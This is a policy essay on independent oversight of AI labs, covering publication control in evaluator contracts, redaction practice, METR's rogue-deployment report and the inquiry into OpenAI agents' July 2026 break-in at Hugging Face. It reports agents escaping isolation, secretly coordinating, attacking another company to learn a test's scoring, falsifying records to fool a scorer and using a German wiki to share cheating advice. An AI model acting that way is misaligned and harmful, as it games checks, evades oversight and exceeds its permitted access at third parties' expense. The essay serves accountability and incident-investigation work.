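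A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would take secrets to rivals. They were discussing whether to have employees watch the evaluators work, and whether to bar evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

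Neither measure requires control over a report, but both have drawbacks. Staff may say less to an evaluator when a colleague is watching. If the second measure covered whole organisations rather than individuals, METR would have had to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, according to the two sources, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that the account didn't apply to all of its work. It said that evaluators it already knew chose their own methods and decided what to publish, while it kept a right to review and approve reports from new firms as they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that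 it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could say when the cuts were large.

Two anonymous sources' account of a negotiation is weak evidence of its outcome, because companies often ask for more than they expect to get. Anthropic's own explanation is stronger evidence. A right to approve a report is editorial control, even if the company uses it only to correct a newcomer's mistakes. It also applies to the firms with the least experience of standing up to a developer. Anthropic could correct errors by commenting on a draft, as most reviewers do. If it keeps the approval right, it should say when a firm no longer counts as new.

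#### What OpenAI agreed to in November

The terms that evaluators published in November are better evidence about OpenAI. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say publicly if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it will list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. These terms are a clear improvement on OpenAI's contracts from a year earlier, which required written approval before publication.

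Transluce will study at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use, but it can't publish any results about such models, which is still a serious restriction. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during internal testing, so the public wouldn't see results from the stage of development that caused the most alarm this year. The board committee will see these results, but Transluce's list of terms doesn't include sending them to a regulator.

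Apollo Research agreed not to publish anything it learned from talking to an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, under a rule Mowshowitz quotes. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that nobody reads a certain alert, Apollo could look for proof in the logs. Without proof, it would have to ask OpenAI for confirmation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

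The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and mistakes, which is fair. But according to NPR, Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. An engineer who wants to report a problem discreetly may therefore never speak to Apollo. If Apollo never learns of the problem, it can't report that OpenAI refused to confirm it.

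### How METR reported on four companies at once

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, was an earlier test of how to turn private evidence into a public document. It assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR describes the procedure as follows.

1. Besides access to its best internal models, each company gave METR non-public information about what they could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was progressing.
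2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and could have the rest removed or made anonymous. Until it approved any disclosure, it could leave the project without anyone announcing its departure.
4. METR wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve.
5. A week before the planned publication date, METR sent them a draft as a courtesy. It made minor corrections and added some information in response to their comments.

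METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments in February and March but could not have made them highly robust. The public report opens with a statement that the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted.

Under the procedure, a company could keep evidence such as a figure out of METR's report, but it couldn't stop METR from stating its conclusions, including that the risk was real. Some earlier agreements had required METR to get a company's approval for the report itself.

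METR is open about the weaknesses. It noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it calls a subjective judgement. Some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. METR says its need for good relations with the companies affected how hard it argued over redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Most editors would cut a poorly supported claim anyway, but avoiding comparisons is worse for readers, because a customer choosing between two suppliers wants to know which one monitors its agents better.

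#### What a reader can infer when a company can leave unseen

Because companies can leave silently, a company's absence from the report is hard to interpret. Suppose, with invented figures, that one company in five has a serious problem with its internal agents, and that companies with such a problem leave half the time, while those without one leave 5% of the time.

- If a company stays, the chance that it has a serious problem falls from 20% to about 12%, before anyone reads a word of the report.
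- If a company leaves and everyone knows it, the chance rises to about 71%.
- If a company is simply missing, it may never have received an invitation. If METR invited each company with a probability of 50%, the chance rises only to about 26%.

Not disclosing a departure therefore hides most of what it would reveal. It also leaves an unusually safe group of companies in the report, so a reader who takes them as typical will underestimate the danger elsewhere. This doesn't weaken METR's findings about the four companies that stayed.

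METR offered the option because nobody had run such a process before, and a cautious company might have refused to join if leaving would look like a confession. That tradeoff was reasonable for a pilot, but a permanent system shouldn't keep making it. One remedy is to announce the participants at the start. Medical journals did something similar when they began refusing to publish trials that researchers hadn't registered in advance, because trials with unfavourable results had tended to go unpublished. Transluce and Apollo Research both announced their OpenAI pilots before doing the work, so people will notice if a report never appears. Another remedy is to publish the number of companies that left without naming them, though there are so few frontier developers that readers could probably guess which ones had left.

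### The White House's unpublished framework

Readers also need to know the rules a developer is supposed to follow. If the government says a model passed its review, people can't tell what that means without knowing what the review required. The Trump administration showed its framework for voluntary reviews to only a few companies.

Most of what outsiders knew came from leaks. According to Transformer, the framework covers models with "state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks", but defines neither term clearly. Press reports said it exempted models with public weights, but a report the next day said the administration was considering including them. The framework also reportedly encourages companies to wait until just before release to share a model with the government, and bars their employees from using the model after that.

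John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, pointed out that the last rule might lead a company that still needs a model for internal work to keep using an earlier, less safe version. If the leak was accurate, this looks like a design mistake. Schulman found it from a brief press description, so experts who could read the whole document might well find others before the rules did any harm.

Both supporters and sceptics of AI regulation objected to the secrecy. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which is sceptical of AI regulation, accepted that the government might need to classify the benchmark but said it had "no good reason to hide how the program works". Brad Carson, who runs the pro-regulation group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that rules can't restrain companies if outsiders don't know what the rules are. The Foundation for American Innovation filed freedom of information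 requests, and a group of Democratic senators demanded access. In September more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to release the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). They warned in their letter of "a loss of public trust" (Semafor, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*).

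Chilson's distinction seems right. A developer that knows the test questions can prepare its model for them, and a foreign government could learn from them which dangers most worry American officials. Neither problem arises from publishing which models the rules cover, when companies must share them and who decides what happens next. If a threshold would reveal a secret, the government could classify that number and publish the rest.

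### When to withhold and when to publish

Three grounds for withholding findings come up repeatedly, and they justify different redactions.

Published findings should redact working methods for getting round a model's safeguards, because such a method can be used to hurt people as soon as it appears, and readers can judge the safeguards without it. The danger usually ends when the developer fixes the flaw, so the redaction should end then too. Instructions for making a pathogen should stay redacted, because no software update makes them safe.

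Public test questions can end up in a model's training data, which may raise its scores even if it is no more capable or better behaved. Evaluators therefore have good reason to keep questions private while they are still using them, but readers who can't see any questions have to trust that the test is good. It would help if evaluators published a few samples and all retired questions, and let a second evaluator examine the rest.

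**Trade secrets** cause harder disputes because the same fact, such as how much computing power a developer gives its internal agents, can matter both to competitors and to anyone judging the risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the labs told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. Giving a range often solves the problem. For example, a reader can learn that agents do between a quarter and a half of a certain job without learning the exact share.

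Companies may also call a finding secret because it is embarrassing. Reuters notes that AI companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock market listings, which gives them an unusually strong reason to avoid bad news. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. This is the right principle, but the agreement allows redactions of confidential evidence behind a conclusion, and most unfavourable findings about a company's internal systems will rest partly on such evidence.

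Publishing findings lets outside readers catch mistakes and other developers learn from them. It also gives companies more reason to prevent failures, since they expect people to read about them. These benefits are less visible in any single dispute, because nobody finds out which errors a reader would have caught in a report that stays private. A developer asking for a redaction, however, can usually describe the harm it fears, so the decision is likely to lean towards secrecy unless the developer has to prove its case each time.

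### A report in four layers

A layered report gives each group of readers a different amount of detail. Suppose an evaluator finds that a developer's monitoring misses three kinds of internal agent. One of them can reach the computers that hold the model's weights, and managers have known this for two months.

1. The regulator and the board get the full report on the same day as the developer's staff. It includes the logs and the agent's exact route to the weights.
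2. Everyone else gets a version with reasoned redactions. The developer must justify each cut on one of a few published grounds, and a mark in the text shows where the cut is and which ground applies. Here the route stays secret until the developer closes it, and a range replaces the exact number of agents. The developer also asks to remove the fact that managers knew, but this request fails because the fact is only embarrassing.
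3. The evaluator writes a short public summary of what it checked, what it found, what it couldn't check and what the developer has fixed.
4. The evaluator states whether the removed material mattered. It might say that readers lose nothing important, that its conclusions stand but readers can't check them, or that the public version gives a misleading picture. In this case the second statement would be accurate.

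The fourth layer should appear in every report. If evaluators comment on a redaction only when they think it is highly relevant, as METR did in its pilot, readers can't tell whether a redaction without a comment was harmless or the evaluator decided not to argue about it.

METR's record suggests that such statements can be informative. In 2025 Anthropic showed METR the redacted and unredacted drafts of a risk report (METR 2025). METR found that the redactions were justified on balance and that the public version marked them accurately. A year later, METR told readers that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. An evaluator that always approved of a company's redactions would be harder to believe.

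Most of the layers already exist somewhere. Some laws require developers to publish audit results, and OpenAI's board committee will get Transluce's complete findings. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has proposed a law that would require developers to publish a risk report at least every six months and notify a government agency of serious security incidents within 15 days. The proposal would give the public and the agency different information, but developers would write their own risk reports.

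The regulator's layer is the hardest to provide in the United States, where no federal agency has a general right to an evaluator's full report. Disputes over redactions therefore stay inside the company, as they will in Transluce's pilot. Brundage and colleagues want arbitration for disputes over access. It would also suit disputes over redactions, if the arbitrator had to decide within a week or two.

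A full report given to a regulator may also stay with the regulator, as CAISSI's reports on model safety now do. An official who ignored a warning would have a reason to keep it private. The evaluator should therefore publish the summary on a date fixed in its contract, without waiting for the regulator's permission.

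## Running an inquiry after an incident: the OpenAI and Hugging Face case

After an incident, a developer and an evaluator have only days to agree on scope, access and redactions, which can take months to negotiate before a routine evaluation. Meanwhile, engineers are still repairing systems and evidence may be disappearing. The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in is the best documented example so far.

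In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, with some of their safety filters switched off. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, now on general release, and the other was a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The models' agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face that peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day.

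### What the investigators agreed to

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed with METR and Redwood Research that two METR employees and one Redwood employee would spend two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, and they published their findings on 26 August. The terms below come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which describes them in unusual detail.

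OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the data dated from 7 July or later. The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test contributed to the incident. OpenAI asked for the last question. It is useful because the test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks can't be solved in the intended way, which gave the agents a reason to cheat. But it also shifts attention to the test from the company that chose to run it.

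The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could ask for more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. METR took no payment, as is its usual policy, but the team used roughly $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models free of charge.

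OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed only thirty excerpts of raw reasoning in the public report, to protect its intellectual property. The private version had more than a hundred, and the investigators paraphrased some of those left out. They also edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on it.

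### What six days could establish

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that their results would look legitimate. This corrected OpenAI's early public account, which said that the agents were looking for answers to the test, when they already had a way to produce them. A model that cheats and tries to cover it up is harder to supervise than one that only cheats. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified, though every case the investigators found was a small experiment. The agents' written reasoning suggested that they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people.

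The investigators also tested whether OpenAI had given them enough data. They picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that they had transcripts from agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board.

They could not have said this after their first visit, when they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They objected that the data was incomplete, and on the third visit OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen simply by whether the agent had used the message board. They learned only then that a word they had taken for a stage of one of the agents' projects was the name of an agent that coordinated much of the work. If they had kept to the two days first planned, they might well have published the mistake.

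#### Relying on AI to read the evidence

The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol because the transcripts were too long for three people to read in six days. At 300 words a minute for eight hours a day, the team could have read about 2.6 million words in that time. Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word), so the team might have finished only one. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

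These agents made mistakes that took the investigators some time to notice. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. One described a plainly deceptive act so charitably that its summary was misleading. When the investigators had a second agent review the act, it suggested that the first agent might have been too harsh.

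GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the incident, and about 5% of the agents ran on it. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied to them but could not rule this out. Having a model from another developer repeat part of the analysis would have been a useful check. OpenAI might have refused to send its transcripts to a rival's servers, but the investigators could have run an open-weight model on OpenAI's machines.

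### What the investigators could not examine

The investigators agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had got into its systems, or whether the company's own investigation and planned remedies were adequate. OpenAI published a 37-page report on the same day, which the investigators had not seen beforehand and whose claims were outside their remit to check. The dates covered by the inquiry also excluded the unauthorised message boards that agents had used during training since May, and a compromise of OpenAI's systems that continued after 13 July.

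As a result, the inquiry explained much about the agents' conduct but very little about the company's. In a letter to OpenAI, Representative Casar (2026) pointed out that the company's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that the tests continued both times. Both dates fall within the period under investigation, but none of the seven questions was about why nobody stopped the tests.

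Casar had sent OpenAI a list of questions in August, and the company replied by referring him to several published documents, including the METR and Redwood report. A company can therefore cite a narrow inquiry in answer to questions that the investigators had agreed not to ask. Casar considered some of his questions unanswered, including how often OpenAI's models had gained unauthorised internet access and whether staff had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests.

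The drawback of the narrow remit became clearer within days. The three investigators inside OpenAI had agreed not to ask whether the July incident was part of a wider pattern. In early September Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a largely dormant German wiki and used it to swap advice on cheating. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this went on for about two months. A group of independent researchers called the Nightingale collective traced more than 15,000 edits to AI agents. The edits were public, so the group didn't need access to OpenAI.

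OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters reported it. It said the incident resembled others it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for reporting such behaviour. The industry does lack a standard, but OpenAI didn't need one to tell its own investigators about the wiki, and no public information shows whether it did.

### Whether the inquiry was independent

Critics mainly object that OpenAI, the company under investigation, decided what the investigators could examine. Senator Blumenthal (2026), citing *The New York Times*, wrote that OpenAI had dictated the terms, and the investigators' own account confirms that it set the dates. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that the terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. Wildeford compared it to investigating a plane crash after someone had destroyed the wreckage, with only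 days to read thousands of pages of logs.

The claim about the logs is accurate, but the claim about the wreckage is overstated. OpenAI says it deactivated and encrypted the research model, which is different from destroying it. It also handed over more than a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted. However, investigators can learn no more from a model they can't use than from one that has been destroyed.

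David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, raised the same objection as Bak-Coleman, that groups like METR depend on being invited back. Krueger wants dozens of investigators with no relationship to the company to have as much time and access as they need. There may not be dozens of qualified people without such ties, but a second team from a different background would have been possible.

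The investigators called their work "an excellent precedent for independent third-party investigation of misalignment incidents". OpenAI let them in while its own inquiry was still going on, although no law required it to. Its staff answered questions openly, and it provided better data when the investigators complained. It also raised the limit on their use of its models from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Without that increase, they could not have analysed as much data in the time they had.

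In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. This worry affected some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. The admission is to their credit, but it also supports Krueger's argument. The report is best described as an independent analysis of evidence within limits that OpenAI set. It is a good precedent for sharing data and being frank about limitations, but it would be a bad one if the next developer treated six days and seven questions as the most anyone could reasonably ask for.

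### What a thorough inquiry would need

METR published its requirements for incident investigations the day before it reached the agreement with OpenAI. The table compares these requirements, as summarised in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, with what the investigators got.

| What METR asked for | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
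| Use of every model involved, to see whether the behaviour recurs | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model that about 95% of the agents ran on |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | Transcripts covering a little over 90% of agents' activity on the message board from 7 to 13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers about the agents and the data |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Nothing, because the origin of the behaviour was out of scope |
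| For the deepest inquiries, retraining a model without some of its data to see what changes | Nothing, for the same reason |
| Weeks or months of work | Six days on the premises |

METR accepts that a narrower first inquiry can give the public basic facts sooner, and this one did that well. But a first inquiry is adequate only if a thorough one follows, and in late November Goyal and colleagues still described the six-day visit as the sole external investigation.

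#### The comparison with air accidents

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want Congress to create a federal body to investigate serious AI incidents, modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents in the United States. According to their summary, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, the safety board can subpoena evidence, interview employees and hire outside experts, and aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records. METR and Redwood had none of these powers, and OpenAI could have ended the inquiry at any time.

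The proposed body could work with private experts such as METR. To protect developers, it would open an investigation only after a clearly defined trigger, keep to that incident and protect some confidential information. One agency would have priority, so a developer wouldn't face several similar inquiries at once. These limits are sensible, but "the incident" should be defined broadly. If OpenAI had been able to define it as a single week in July, even a federal investigator might not have looked at the wiki.

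An inquiry into an AI incident also differs from one into a plane crash because AI agents can alter the records of what they did. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator control of the system that hosted it. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had changed the messages but couldn't rule it out. A duty to preserve evidence would therefore have to apply from the first alert, before anyone knows how serious the incident is.

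On the other hand, an investigator who has the model can run it again under different conditions, which an air crash investigator cannot do with a crash. That is the best way to find out whether the agents would have done something worse, another question the agreement left out. OpenAI gave up this advantage when it sealed the research model. That was a reasonable precaution after a break-in, but investigators could have tested the model on machines with no outside connection.

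### Whether the law required a report

California's SB 53 was the only American state law of its kind in force at the time, but the state decided it didn't apply. On 10 August an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examine the law's four categories of reportable incident. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury, so they didn't apply. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and it has three parts.

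- The model must have used deceptive techniques against the developer. In July, when Arnold and Llerena were writing, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide anything.
- The deception must have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats OpenAI's test as excluded for this reason. But the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception, so this condition was arguably met.
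- The deception must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest part to satisfy, because the incident injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

The METR and Redwood findings bear on the first part, since some agents did falsify records, though apparently to mislead a scoring program. Lawyers could dispute whether that counts as deceiving the developer. But the findings came out more than two weeks after the state official answered. If a reporting duty depends on whether a model was deceptive, people have to know in advance what an inquiry is meant to establish. Arnold and Llerena would instead require a basic report whenever an incident is unexpected, reveals advanced abilities in a dangerous field or exposes a security failure.

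New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words, so their laws will have the same gap. Even a compulsory report under these laws needs little more than a date and a short summary. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. Wiener is defending his own work, but that bill would also have required yearly outside audits, which might have found the weak monitoring before July. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it.

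EU law probably did require a report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The European Commission has confirmed that it received a report from OpenAI about the German wiki, but has not given the date. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by October the AI Office was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks on other companies. Lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches, and OpenAI could argue that the research model was never on the European market. If the AI Office wins that argument, it could examine the research model, which METR and Redwood couldn't use.

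California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, claiming that a lack of safeguards led to the hack (CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026)). A court can order OpenAI to produce documents about those safeguards, which the investigators had agreed not to assess. But a lawsuit may take years, and because its purpose is to decide who is liable, the engineers who know most will have reason to say as little as possible.

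### Terms to settle before the next incident

A developer and a supervisor could agree on most of the following today, when neither knows whom the terms will favour.

1. Define what triggers an inquiry. An agent that gets out of its test environment or enters someone else's system should be enough, without proof of injury or deception.
2. Have someone other than the developer choose the investigators, from a list that both sides have already vetted. Include at least two organisations, so that one can check the other's work.
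3. Let the investigators extend the dates and add questions when the evidence leads them elsewhere. The remit should always include what the company knew, when it knew it and why it didn't act sooner.
4. Copy logs, transcripts and messages at the first alert to storage that neither the agents nor the staff involved can change.
5. Keep every model involved, and let investigators run it on isolated machines.
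6. Keep evidence that people can read. OpenAI's own tests found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, reveals much less about possible misbehaviour than that of earlier models. Blumenthal asked the company how this would affect oversight and records of its agents' actions. An inquiry like the one in July would be much harder without readable reasoning.
7. Set a deadline of a few weeks for the basic facts, but none for the full inquiry. Fund both from a source that the developer doesn't control.
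8. Decide which AI models may analyse the evidence and how much of their work people must check. A model involved in the incident shouldn't be the only one.
9. Guarantee private interviews with the people who received the alerts and the managers above them, and protect those people from retaliation.
10. Fix a publication date and the permitted grounds for redaction, and limit the developer's comments on the draft to factual errors and those grounds.
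11. Name the official who receives the full report and has to reply to it in public. The victim should get whatever it needs to secure its own systems straight away. Hugging Face waited five days after its announcement before OpenAI publicly took responsibility, and five weeks more for the outside report.
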